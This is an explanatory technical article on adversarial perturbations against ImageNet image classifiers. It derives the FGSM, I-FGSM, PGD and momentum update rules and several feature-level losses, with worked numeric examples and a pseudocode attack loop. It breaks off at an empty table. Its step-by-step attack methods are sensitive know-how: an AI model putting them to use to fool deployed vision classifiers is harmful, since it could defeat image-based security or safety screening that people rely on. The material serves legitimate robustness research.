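# Adversarial perturbations made by iteratively minimising a feature loss on ImageNet classifiers

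## What is an adversarial perturbation, and how does iterative FGSM find one?

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to the pixels of an image that makes an image classifier give the wrong label. The changed image usually looks the same to a person. Most methods compute the change by following the gradient of a loss on the classifier's final scores, which moves the pixels in a direction that makes the correct label less likely. Another family of methods takes small, repeated gradient steps that lower a number computed from the network's internal activations, and the disrupted activations lead to the wrong label. Both families have the same task, the same limit on how much a pixel may change, and most of the same procedure, the core of which is the iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM).

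### The task and the classifier

The task comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly contest that gave the task its standard form. The contest uses photographs from Flickr and other search engines, each labelled by hand with one of 1,000 categories. No category contains another, but many are similar, such as different breeds of sled dog, so a wrong label can be nearly right or absurd.

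An ImageNet classifier is a chain of layers. A typical input is an image of 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 numbers. The first layer turns these numbers into a feature map, which is an array of activations, and each later layer computes a new feature map from the previous one. We write f_k(x) for the feature map that layer k produces for image x. The last layer turns the final features into 1,000 scores called logits, one per class. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the predicted label is the class with the highest probability.

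Training needs a measure of how wrong the network's output is. For classifiers this is nearly always the cross-entropy loss, J(x, y) = −log p(y|x), where y is the true class and p(y|x) is the probability the network gives it. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training changes the weights to lower J while the images stay fixed. An output-loss attack instead changes the pixels to raise J, with the weights fixed. Backpropagation computes the derivatives in both cases.

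### How far a pixel may move

The size of the perturbation must be limited, because otherwise an attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else. The limit is usually on the perturbation's L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single colour value. An attack with budget ε must satisfy |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i, where x is the original image and x′ is the altered one.

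On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a colour value of 100 may end anywhere from 96 to 104 under ε = 4, from 92 to 108 under ε = 8, and from 84 to 116 under ε = 16. These are shifts of up to 1.6, 3.1 and 6.3 per cent of the full range. (Papers that rescale pixels to lie between 0 and 1 write the same budgets as 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255.) The limit applies to each value separately, so an attack may change every value in the image by the full ε. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) goes no higher than 16 in most of its experiments because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all. The NIPS 2017 contest on attacks and defences kept 16 as its maximum, drawing budgets at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*).

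In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a single linear unit to explain why such small shifts matter. The unit multiplies its inputs by weights w and adds up the results. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output grows by ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. The effect therefore grows in proportion to the number of inputs, even when ε stays the same. With 1,000 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and a shift of 4, the output moves by 40. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and typically move it by a little over 1. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for small shifts to add up in the same way. They also changed the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gave to a photograph, using a shift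 equal to the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

### Four update rules

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper, makes the linear argument into an attack:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here ∇ₓJ is the gradient, the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each colour value, and sign replaces each entry with +1, −1 or 0. Near x, the loss changes by roughly the sum of gᵢηᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient at value i and ηᵢ is the change made there. Under the budget, no term can exceed ε|gᵢ|, and setting ηᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) makes every term reach that maximum. This step is therefore exactly optimal for a simplified problem in which the loss is linear and the L∞ limit is the only constraint. A colour value with a tiny gradient changes by as much as one with a huge gradient.

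FGSM needs one backward pass through the network. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that it was designed to be fast, rather than to find the smallest perturbation that works. It works less well over a long step because the loss does not stay linear. Kurakin and colleagues ran it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images against Inception-v3, a Google classifier. Even the smallest perturbation budgets (ε) they tried cut accuracy by half, but raising ε as far as 32 reduced it hardly any further.

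Their remedy was to take many short steps and recompute the gradient after each. This is I-FGSM, which they named the basic iterative method, or BIM:

x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip{xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y))}

The subscript t counts the steps, up to a total of T, and α is the distance each value moves in one step. Clip works on each colour value separately and returns

min(255, xᵢ + ε, max(0, xᵢ − ε, x′ᵢ))

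where x′ᵢ is the value that the step has just proposed. This does two jobs. It keeps the value within ε of the original, and it keeps it between 0 and 255 so that the result is still an image. With ε = 16 and α = 2, a value that starts at 100 and rises at every step reaches 116 after eight steps; the ninth would take it to 118, and clipping puts it back at 116. A value that starts at 250 can rise only to 255. Many papers set α = ε/T, in which case T steps cannot overrun the budget and only the 0–255 limit ever bites.

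Projected gradient descent (PGD) in its L∞ form is I-FGSM with a different starting point. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the attack as a constrained maximisation, the search for the permitted change δ that makes J(x + δ, y) largest, and they begin from a random point inside the budget:

x₀ = x + u, with each uᵢ drawn uniformly from −ε to ε

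After that, the update is the same as the one above. The name "projected gradient descent" is unfortunate, as Kurakin and colleagues remark in the competition report, because it already meant a general optimisation method and because I-FGSM also projects when it clips. "Descent" can also mislead, since the attack increases the loss J, although this is equivalent to decreasing −J.

The random start lets an experimenter repeat the attack and check whether the result depends on the starting point. Mądry and colleagues did this with 100,000 starts per image for a handful of images, and the final losses were tightly clustered. This is decent evidence that a single run gets about as far as gradient steps can. However, they used MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each and much smaller images than ImageNet.

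MI-FGSM adds momentum. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, keep a running sum g of past gradients and take the sign of that:

g₀ = 0,  gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Clip{xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)}

The double bars with subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Dividing by this sum puts the gradients of different steps on one scale, because their sizes vary a good deal between steps. The decay factor μ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep. At μ = 0 the rule becomes I-FGSM, since the rescaling doesn't change the signs of the gradient's entries. At μ = 1, the usual choice, g is the sum of all the rescaled gradients so far. Dong and colleagues found that accumulating gradients this way makes successive steps point in more similar directions. They think this moves the image past small peaks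 in the loss that exist only in the network under attack.

All four rules use the sign of the gradient, which optimisation theorists have criticised. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, note that sign(g) is the gradient with each value divided by its absolute value. PGD is therefore an ordinary projected gradient method whose step size depends only on the current gradient, and such a method can fail to converge even on simple convex problems. This matters little in practice on the attacked network itself, because the iterative rules already succeed on nearly every image there.

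### The same rule with another loss

Feature-minimising attacks are gradient attacks too. Nothing in the four rules requires the loss to be cross-entropy. Put in its place a loss L computed from a feature map f_k(x), change the plus to a minus because L should fall, and the result is

xₜ₊₁ = Clip{xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ))}

Backpropagation now starts at layer k instead of at the class scores, and the rest of the procedure is unchanged. Papers have proposed several choices of L.

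*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) sorts more than a hundred attacks into six classes, according to which part of the attack a paper changed. It puts I-FGSM and MI-FGSM in the "gradient-based" class and feature losses in the "advanced objective function" class, but it runs the second class with MI-FGSM as the default update rule. When a feature loss with momentum beats plain I-FGSM, some of the gain may therefore come from the momentum. Only a comparison under the same update rule can separate the two effects.

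### White-box and transfer tests

In a white-box test, the attacker has full access to the network, including its weights. The source model, which supplies the gradients, is also the target model, on which the attack is scored. In a transfer test, the target is a different network that the attacker never accesses. In intermediate settings, the attacker may query the target and see its outputs. Dong and colleagues suggest that attacks can transfer because networks trained on the same task learn similar boundaries between classes.

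The two tests can rank the same attacks in opposite orders. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) computed perturbations on Inception-v3 with ε = 16, and with T = 10 for the iterative attacks. They then counted how often four networks misclassified the perturbed images.

| Attack, made on Inception-v3 | Inception-v3 (white-box) | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-101 |
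|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.2% | 32.1% | 31.7% | 32.3% |
| I-FGSM | 100.0% | 27.5% | 23.0% | 20.9% |
| PGD | 99.8% | 18.9% | 14.7% | 14.4% |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0% | 54.3% | 50.6% | 44.0% |

I-FGSM always fools its source network but transfers to the other three networks less well than single-step FGSM. The common explanation is that its many small steps overfit the perturbation to details of the source that the other networks lack. PGD's random start lowers transfer further, while adding momentum to I-FGSM roughly doubles its transfer. Differences of a few points between papers deserve less trust. For the same source, target, budget and iteration count, Dong and colleagues measured 22.8 per cent for I-FGSM on Inception-v4, while Yin and colleagues report 27.5.

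Papers also differ in how they measure an attack's success. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) defines the fooling rate as the share of images whose predicted label changes. Wang and colleagues use a success rate, the share of attacked images that the target gets wrong. If a target already misclassifies 5 per cent of the clean images, an attack that does nothing has a fooling rate of 0 per cent but a success rate of 5 per cent. Dong and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only on images that all their networks classified correctly before the attack. Without this step, the success rate can be high even for an attack that does little. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, one adversarially trained network (trained on attacked images as a defence) has an error rate between 39.7 and 40.6 per cent under FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM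 alike. Because the rate barely changes from one attack to another, it probably reflects mistakes on clean images more than the strength of any attack.

The attacks described so far are untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack must produce one particular label, so each update changes the image in a direction that lowers the loss for that label: xₜ₊₁ = Clip{xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y_target))}. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues introduced a version that targets the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, so that a dog is classified as an aeroplane, for example, rather than as another breed of dog. Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer. In the 2017 contest, the best untargeted entry fooled the defences on 78 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 40 per cent for the best targeted entry.

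### The usual images and networks

The field's usual test set also comes from that contest. Its organisers wanted pictures that no participant could have trained on, so they collected new photographs, labelled them with a trained ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. They released 1,000 for development and kept 5,000 secret for the final scoring. Papers call the 1,000 development images the "ImageNet-compatible" or NIPS 2017 set. Each image comes with a true label and a target label. Because a classifier proposed the labels, the set may lean towards pictures that are easy for classifiers. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing with human viewers whether altered images pass as real, rejected the set partly because some of its images carry watermarks or look edited. Dong and colleagues and Yin and colleagues each picked 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set instead.

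Most published results come from convolutional networks designed between 2014 and 2016, including Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2, VGG-16 and various ResNets, together with a few adversarially trained Inception variants. Newer image classifiers often use transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and the results do not carry over to them unchanged. With a ResNet-50 as source and ε = 16, Wang and colleagues measured success rates for MI-FGSM of 57.9 per cent on VGG-16, 28.1 per cent on the transformer Swin and 14.5 per cent on ViT, the original vision transformer. The corresponding rates for I-FGSM were 36.5, 15.7 and 7.5 per cent.

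## Which losses over features are minimised?

The I-FGSM update works with any loss that has a gradient, so attacks that minimise a feature loss differ mainly in the loss L they use. Minimising L may raise or lower the activations themselves. Some losses push the activations towards zero, and others push them towards a common value, away from their original values, or towards the features of another photograph.

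In the formulas below, a = f_k(x′) is the feature map of the altured image, c = f_k(x) is the feature map of the clean image, and aᵢ and cᵢ are single activations. In a convolutional network, a feature map has a height, a width and a number of channels, and each channel holds the responses of one learned filter across the image. Layer conv3.3 of VGG-16, a common choice for these attacks, has 56 × 56 positions and 256 channels, or 802,816 activations. The example used below to compare the losses has only one position and four channels, with clean activations c = (0, 2, 4, 6).

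Backpropagation carries the derivatives of L from the activations back to the pixels:

∂L/∂x′ⱼ = Σᵢ (∂L/∂aᵢ) · (∂aᵢ/∂x′ⱼ)

The second factor depends on the network. The first depends on the loss, and its sign gives the direction in which activation i should change to reduce the loss, which is down if the derivative is positive and up if it is negative. The attack cannot move every activation in the direction that reduces the loss, because conv3.3 has over five times as many activations as the image has values to adjust. VGG-16 takes an image of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 colour values.

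Two losses give identical signed steps if their gradients differ only by a positive factor. I-FGSM therefore behaves the same whether L is a norm or its square. So does MI-FGSM, because it rescales each gradient before adding it to the running sum. The factor matters when an attack sums losses from several layers, because it changes each layer's weight in the sum.

### Making activations small

The simplest loss is the length of the feature map, treated as one long vector:

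L = ‖a‖₂ = √(Σᵢ aᵢ²),  ∂L/∂aᵢ = aᵢ / ‖a‖₂

Minimising the norm of the features requires no label or second image. The loss pushes each activation towards zero in proportion to its size. In the example, the norm is 7.48 and its gradient is (0, 0.27, 0.53, 0.80), so the largest activation gets the strongest push. The loss reaches its minimum of zero when every activation is zero, and the layers above would then receive the same input for every image.

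*LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) describes an attack called "layerwise origin-target synthesis", which uses a Euclidean loss to move an image's features at one layer towards a target t. The target may be the features of another image or any other array of the right shape. The plain norm is the special case t = 0.

Many networks pass a layer's output through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. If the loss is computed on the feature map after the ReLU, the attack cannot lower any activation below zero. The ReLU's derivative is also zero for negative inputs, so no loss computed after it can produce a gradient through an inactive unit. A step may activate such a unit by accident, and the attack can then only lower its activation again at the next step.

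### Making activations uniform

Dispersion Reduction lowers the spread of the activations instead of their size. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, started from an analogy with image contrast. Objects in a photograph become impossible to make out when the contrast is low enough, and they expected something similar to happen inside the network when the activations in a feature map hardly vary. They considered variance and the Gini coefficient as measures of spread and chose the standard deviation for its simplicity:

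L = std(a) = √( Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)² / (n − 1) ),  ∂L/∂aᵢ = (aᵢ − ā) / ((n − 1) · std(a))

Here n is the number of activations and ā is their mean over all positions and channels of the chosen layer. The attack needs no label. Jia and colleagues wanted one perturbation to work against classifiers, object detectors and text readers, which do not share a set of labels.

In the example, the mean is 3, the standard deviation is 2.58 and the gradient is (−0.39, −0.13, 0.13, 0.39). A descent step therefore lowers the activations at 4 and 6, as it would with the plain norm, but raises those at 0 and 2. The standard deviation reaches its minimum of zero for any feature map with the same value everywhere.

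Adding a constant to every activation leaves the standard deviation unchanged, and the entries of the gradient sum to zero, so the loss does not directly push the mean activation up or down. Jia and colleagues explain the attack as suppression, in which the perturbation lowers the activations, leaving few features to detect and making the image "feature-less". Their formula does not require this, since a map in which every activation is 6 has the same loss as a map of zeros. Suppression is more plausible when the loss is computed on features after a ReLU, because no gradient then passes through inactive units. The attack still pushes down units above the mean, but it pushes up only the active units below the mean.

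A longer paper on the same attack, *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (Lu, Jia and colleagues, 2019), gives a gradient that is too large by a factor of 2√(n − 1) under the usual definition of the standard deviation. At conv3.3 of VGG-16 this factor is about 1,800. The gradient's direction is still right, so a signed step is unaffected, but subtracting the printed gradient directly from the pixels would produce a far larger step than the correct gradient would.

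### Lowering the strong and raising the weak

Making a feature map uniform removes the difference between strong and weak responses. The Feature Disruptive Attack, introduced in *FDA* (Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu, 2019), goes further and aims to make the strong responses weak and the weak ones strong. Ganeshan and colleagues had noticed that output-loss attacks leave much of the original photograph in the features even when the label changes. They showed this with feature inversion, which searches for an image whose features match a given feature map. Inverting the features of a PGD-attacked image produced a result much like the inversion of the clean image.

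"FDA: Feature Disruptive Attack" also reports the cosine distance between clean and attacked features just before the final classification layer, averaged over 1,000 images with ε = 8 and ten iterations. Cosine distance is 0 for two vectors that point the same way and 1 for two at right angles. On ResNet-152 the distance was 0.81 for FDA and between 0.37 and 0.60 for three versions of PGD. The gap was much smaller on Inception-v3, with 0.55 for FDA and 0.51 for the closest version of PGD, so how much of the features an output-loss attack leaves intact depends a good deal on the network.

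FDA begins by sorting the activations of the clean image. At each position in a layer it takes the mean across channels, marks the activations above that mean as strong and marks those below it as weak. The marks stay fixed for the rest of the attack. With S_k for the strong activations of layer k and W_k for the weak ones, the loss is

L = Σ_k ( log ‖a_S_k‖₂ − log ‖a_W_k‖₂ )

where a_S_k and a_W_k are the current values of the two groups over the whole layer, and the sum runs over every layer that ends in a non-linearity such as ReLU. The derivatives within one layer are

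∂L/∂aᵢ = aᵢ / ‖a_S_k‖₂² for a strong activation

∂L/∂aᵢ = −aᵢ / ‖a_W_k‖₂² for a weak one

In the example, the activations 4 and 6 are strong, 0 and 2 are weak, and the gradient is (0, −0.50, 0.08, 0.12). The gradient is largest in magnitude for the activation of 2, because that activation supplies the whole norm of the weak group, so a small rise in it changes the ratio a great deal. The gradient is zero for the activation of 0. Dispersion Reduction has a non-zero derivative there, although a ReLU would block it.

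Ganeshan and colleagues first write the layer objective as the difference between two norms, then take the logarithm of each norm. This makes the loss depend on the ratio of the norms. Doubling every activation in a layer does not change this ratio, so a layer cannot dominate the sum over layers just because its activations are large.

FDA's stated aim is to weaken the activations that support the current prediction. It does this without a label by treating activations above the mean as the supporting ones. Ganeshan and colleagues accept that this is only an approximation, since a strong response need not favour the predicted class. Other losses weight each activation by an estimate of its importance. Ganeshan and colleagues also tried the median and the interquartile mean as thresholds, and found the mean across channels most effective. FDA computes this mean separately at each position,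 so even a patch of plain sky has both strong and weak channels. A single threshold for the whole layer might mark almost everything there as weak.

The loss falls without limit as the strong activations approach zero while the weak ones stay above zero, and as the weak activations grow. Only the pixel budget and the network constrain how far the loss can fall.

### Moving away from the clean features

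The next loss does not specify where the activations should end up, as long as it is far from where they began:

L = −‖a − c‖₂,  ∂L/∂aᵢ = −(aᵢ − cᵢ) / ‖a − c‖₂

Papers usually describe this attack as maximising the distance, which is the same as minimising its negative. The gradient pushes each activation further from its clean value in the direction it has already moved. The loss has no minimum, because a − c can always be longer. After a ReLU, an activation can still rise without limit but cannot fall below zero.

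Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018), in *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*, use this loss alone, with no label, at conv3.3 of VGG-16. They call the attack the neural representation distortion method (NRDM). The idea comes from image restoration, where researchers use the distance between VGG features to measure visible damage to a picture and reduce that distance to repair it. NRDM increases the distance. The loss is a mean squared error in the paper's text and an unsquared norm in its algorithm, but both give the same signed step once the features have moved.

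They had a second reason for trying it. When they ran I-FGSM on Inception-v3 for more iterations, the feature distance shrank and the perturbations worked less well on Inception-v4. With MI-FGSM, the distance did not shrink in this way. This suggested that increasing the distance directly would help perturbations transfer, though a correlation seen in two attacks is weak evidence that greater distance causes better transfer.

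The table gives four losses for some feature maps the example could end up with. An attack moves towards a lower loss.

| Feature map a | Norm | Standard deviation | FDA log-ratio | Minus distance from clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 4, 6), unchanged | 7.48 | 2.58 | 1.28 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0), silent | 0 | 0 | undefined | −7.48 |
| (3, 3, 3, 3), uniform | 6.00 | 0 | 0 | −4.47 |
| (6, 4, 2, 0), reversed | 7.48 | 2.58 | −1.28 | −8.94 |
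| (0, 4, 8, 12), doubled | 14.97 | 5.16 | 1.28 | −7.48 |

Reversing the order of the channels completely changes what the features indicate but leaves their norm and standard deviation unchanged. Doubling every activation gives the same distance loss as setting them all to zero. An attack that uses the distance loss may therefore amplify features in one image and suppress them in another, depending on which is easier to achieve by changing the pixels.

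Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, combine feature distance with the ordinary output loss. Their attack, TAP, was a response to vanishing gradients: in a deep network the gradient of the cross-entropy can be extremely small by the time it reaches the pixels, and a loss in the middle of the network has a shorter way back. Written as a minimisation, the loss is

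L = −J(x′, y) − λ Σ_k ‖T(a_k) − T(c_k)‖₂ − η Σᵢ |Rᵢ(x′ − x)|

where a_k and c_k are the feature maps at layer k, and λ = 0.05 and η = 1,000 keep the three terms at comparable sizes. TAP needs a label y because of the first term. Zhou and colleagues use the network's own prediction instead of the true label, to avoid "label leaking", in which a perturbation computed from the true label gives that label away.

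The function T in the middle term takes the square root of each activation's size and keeps its sign, after rescaling the layer's activations to between 0 and 1. This makes changes in small activations count for more. A change from 0 to 0.01 adds as much to the distance as a change from 0.81 to 1, because the square root rises by 0.1 in both cases. Under the plain distance, the second change would count 19 times as much.

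In the last term, R averages the perturbation over three-by-three neighbourhoods of pixels, and the loss falls as these averages grow in size. Opposite changes to neighbouring pixels cancel in the average, so the term favours smooth patterns in which neighbouring pixels change in the same direction. Zhou and colleagues argue that convolutional filters smooth out fine-grained noise from one layer to the next, and that broader patterns survive better, including in networks other than the source.

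### Why the distance loss needs a push at the start

I-FGSM starts from the clean image, where the gradient of the distance loss is zero. At x′ = x the two feature maps are equal, so the derivative of the squared distance with respect to each activation, 2(aᵢ − cᵢ), is zero, and so is the gradient at every pixel. I-FGSM steps by the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so the image does not change. Every later step starts from the same image, so after T steps the attack returns the original.

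Without the square, the derivative is (aᵢ − cᵢ)/‖a − c‖₂, which is zero divided by zero at the clean image. The distance has a sharp point there, like |t| at t = 0, where the slope changes from −1 to +1. If the software returns zero for this undefined derivative, the attack is stuck, and if it returns "not a number", the error spreads to the pixels.

The feature distance is smallest at the clean image, so an attack that maximises it from there has no gradient to follow at the first step. Naseer and colleagues therefore add random noise to the image before that step, much as PGD does. PGD could work without the noise because cross-entropy normally has a usable gradient at the clean image, but NRDM needs some initial displacement. Naseer and colleagues chose random noise over a designed transformation because a designed one might bias the attack.

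A first-order approximation shows how the starting noise affects the final perturbation. Let A be the matrix of derivatives ∂aᵢ/∂x′ⱼ at the clean image. A small perturbation u changes the features by about Au, so the squared distance is about ‖Au‖₂² and its gradient with respect to u is about 2AᵀAu. If each step added a small multiple α of this gradient, it would multiply the perturbation by I + 2αAᵀA, where I is the identity matrix. Over many steps, the components of u that change the features most would grow fastest and come to dominate, so the noise needs to contain only a little of them. I-FGSM uses the sign of the gradient instead, which changes the steps, but the result still depends on the noise. To this approximation, starting from −u instead of u gives exactly the opposite perturbation, and the two may not fool the classifier equally well.

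TAP starts from the clean image without added noise, which works because its cross-entropy term supplies a gradient. If the software treats the undefined derivatives of the feature distance as zero, the first step is an ordinary I-FGSM step on the output loss. The feature distance then affects only the last four of the five iterations that Zhou and colleagues use.

The plain norm and the standard deviation have a nonzero gradient at the clean image, since the features of an ordinary photograph are neither all zero nor all equal. FDA's log-ratio does too, as long as both groups contain active units.

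### Moving towards another image's features

The oldest of these losses measures distance from a different photograph. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, take a "guide" image x_g and change the original image until its features at one layer resemble those of the guide:

L = ‖a − g‖₂², with g = f_k(x_g),  ∂L/∂aᵢ = 2(aᵢ − gᵢ)

The loss reaches its minimum of zero at a = g. Minimising it pushes each activation up or down towards the guide's value. If the guide's features in the example were (6, 0, 0, 2), the gradient at the clean image would be (−12, 4, 8, 8), and the attack would raise the first channel and lower the other three.

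According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the attacker must supply a guide image of a different class and a layer, but no target label. In practice the attack behaves much like a targeted one. Sabour and colleagues tested it on 100 random pairs of ImageNet pictures, using a late layer of CaffeNet (an early ImageNet classifier), and found that 95 per cent of the altered images were assigned the guide's class.

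Sabour and colleagues also measured how close an attack can get to its minimum within a small budget. At the same late layer, with no colour value changing by more than 5, the attack cut the distance to the guide to less than 0.8 of its original value in all but 0.1 per cent of pairs. Many of the altered images had features closer to the guide's than any other image in the guide's class did. Layers near the pixels were harder to control. When they attacked an early convolutional layer and reconstructed images from its features, the results were a mixture of the original and the guide. Such layers also needed a larger budget than the 10 that was enough for other layers.

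Their original attack uses L-BFGS-B, a general optimisation method that estimates the curvature of the loss and keeps each variable between fixed limits. CleverHans, a software library of standard attacks, later included a version that takes signed steps instead, in the style of I-FGSM. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, list this version's settings as ε, the step size, the number of iterations and the layer.

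### Raising activations on purpose

Fast Feature Fool shows most plainly that an attack can disrupt features without suppressing them. Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, wanted a universal perturbation, a single pattern δ that fools the classifier when added to almost any photograph. They also wanted to compute it without any photographs. They feed δ to the network on its own and lower the loss

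L = −log( ∏_k l̄_k(δ) ) = −Σ_k log l̄_k(δ)

where l̄_k(δ) is the mean activation of layer k after its ReLU. Lowering this number raises the mean activation at each layer. The derivative with respect to any activation in layer k is −1/s_k, where s_k is the sum of that layer's activations. Every activation in a layer therefore gets the same upward push, and the quietest layers get the strongest one. Mopuri and Garg found that multiplying the layer means gave stronger perturbations than adding them, and they attribute this to the product's requiring all layers to rise together.

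The attack starts from random noise and clips δ after every update so that no value exceeds 10 in magnitude. It needs neither an image nor a label. The loss has no minimum to reach, so the optimisation stops when the loss levels off or when the fooling rate on a small set of held-out images peaks. The perturbation is meant to make filters respond to patterns that are not in the image and mask the responses that distinguish one photograph from another.

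The pattern changed the predicted label for 82 per cent of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images on VGG-F, a relatively shallow network, and for 44 per cent on VGG-19, which is much deeper. Changing labels with a single precomputed pattern is harder than with a perturbation fitted to each image, so these figures are not comparable with the success rates of I-FGSM.

Researchers disagree about how well the approach transfers to other networks. Mopuri and Garg reported an average fooling rate of 41 per cent on networks other than the source, which is low for a perturbation fitted to each image but substantial for one computed without data. Naseer and colleagues later objected that a pattern computed without any image overfits the source network and transfers very poorly.

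Ganeshan and colleagues report poor results from attacking single images with a simple adaptation of a later universal method by Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu. This is evidence against applying a data-free objective unchanged to individual images. It is weaker evidence against raising activations in general, because FDA also raises activations but uses the clean image to choose which ones.

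## How does the optimisation run, step by step?

The same short loop minimises all of these losses. It starts from the clean image x and changes a copy x′:

```
x′ ← x
repeat T times:
    a  ← f_k(x′)                     forward pass, up to layer k
    L  ← loss(a)                     a single number
    g  ← gradient of L at x′         backward pass, from layer k to the pixels
    x′ ← x′ − α · sign(g)            signed step downhill
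    x′ ← clip(x′, x − ε, x + ε)      keep to the budget
    x′ ← clip(x′, 0, 255)            keep to valid pixel values
return x′
```

For a pure distance loss, the first line also adds a little noise. The loop never computes the class scores, so the attacker must run the finished image through the whole network to learn whether the label has changed.

The two clips give the same result in either order, because the clean value lies inside both ranges. Some published versions of the loop include only one clip. Jia and colleagues clip only to the budget, so their algorithm as printed could raise a colour value of 250 to 266. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) clips only to the valid range and stays within the budget by taking ten steps of ε/10.

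### What a step costs

Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, as in I-FGSM, but the passes can be shorter because layers above k don't affect the loss. In VGG-16, the layers up to and including conv3.3 account for about 60 per cent of the multiplications in a forward pass, so an attack on conv3.3 can skip the remaining 40 per cent or so. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* does this by cutting the source network off at the chosen layer and attaching an auxiliary network that supplies the loss.

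Some feature losses require running all or nearly all of the network. FDA sums terms from every non-linearity, so its passes must run almost to the end. TAP's loss includes the cross-entropy, which requires the class scores.

Attacks that weight features by their importance also need the class scores, at least to find the weights. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, make 30 copies of the image, each with random pixels blanked out. They run every copy through the whole network and take the gradient of the true class's logit with respect to layer k. The average of these gradients gives the weights for their attack, FIA. Its loop takes only ten steps, so finding the weights takes more computation than the loop, although a graphics processor can process the copies in parallel. *Enhancing the Transferability via Feature-Momentum Adversarial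 Attack* (2022) updates the weights at every step instead, so each step needs a pass through the whole network.

### An example with two pixels

The following network is small enough to attack by hand. Its image has two pixels, x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 6, and its only hidden layer has two features:

a₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  a₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 0.5·x₁)

Class A scores a₁ and class B scores a₂ + 1. On the clean image, a₁ = 4 and a₂ = 1, so A scores 4, B scores 2 and the label is A. The attack minimises half the squared norm of the features, L = ½(a₁² + a₂²), with α = 1 and ε = 2, so the first pixel can end anywhere from 8 to 12 and the second from 4 to 8.

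**First step.** The derivative of L with respect to each feature is the feature itself, so backpropagation starts with (4, 1). Raising x₁ by one unit raises a₁ by 1 and lowers a₂ by 0.5. Raising x₂ by one unit lowers a₁ by 1 and raises a₂ by 1. The pixel gradient is therefore

∂L/∂x₁ = 4·1 + 1·(−0.5) = 3.5

∂L/∂x₂ = 4·(−1) + 1·1 = −3

A signed gradient-descent step lowers the first pixel by 1 and raises the second by 1, giving (9, 7). The features become 2 and 2.5, and the loss falls from 8.5 to 5.125. Class B now leads 3.5 to 2, so the label has already changed. The second feature has risen from 1 to 2.5, even though the attack minimises the size of the features. The loss still falls because the first feature started four times as large, and its square falls by more than the second's rises.

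In the second step, backpropagation starts with (2, 2.5), and the pixel gradient is (0.75, 0.5). Both entries are positive, so both pixels decrease, to (8, 6), which returns the second pixel to its original value. The features are now 2 and 2, and the loss is 4.

In the third step, the gradient is (1, 0). The second pixel stays at 6 because the sign of zero is zero. The first pixel moves to 7, and clipping returns it to 8. Every later step repeats this one, so the pixels stay at (8, 6).

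No permitted image has a lower loss. For any x₁, the loss is lowest when the second pixel is ¾x₁, which makes both features x₁/4 and the loss x₁²/16. That loss is smallest when x₁ is as low as the budget allows.

I-FGSM follows the cross-entropy for the correct label A. With two classes this loss is log(1 + e^(B−A)), so raising it means raising B's lead over A. While both features are active, that lead is

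B − A = 2x₂ − 1.5x₁ + 1

The signs of its gradient do not change, so the first pixel should always go down and the second up. I-FGSM therefore also moves to (9, 7) at the first step, but it moves to (8, 8) at the second, and clipping keeps both pixels there.

| Point reached | Pixels | a₁ | a₂ | Score A | Score B | Feature loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
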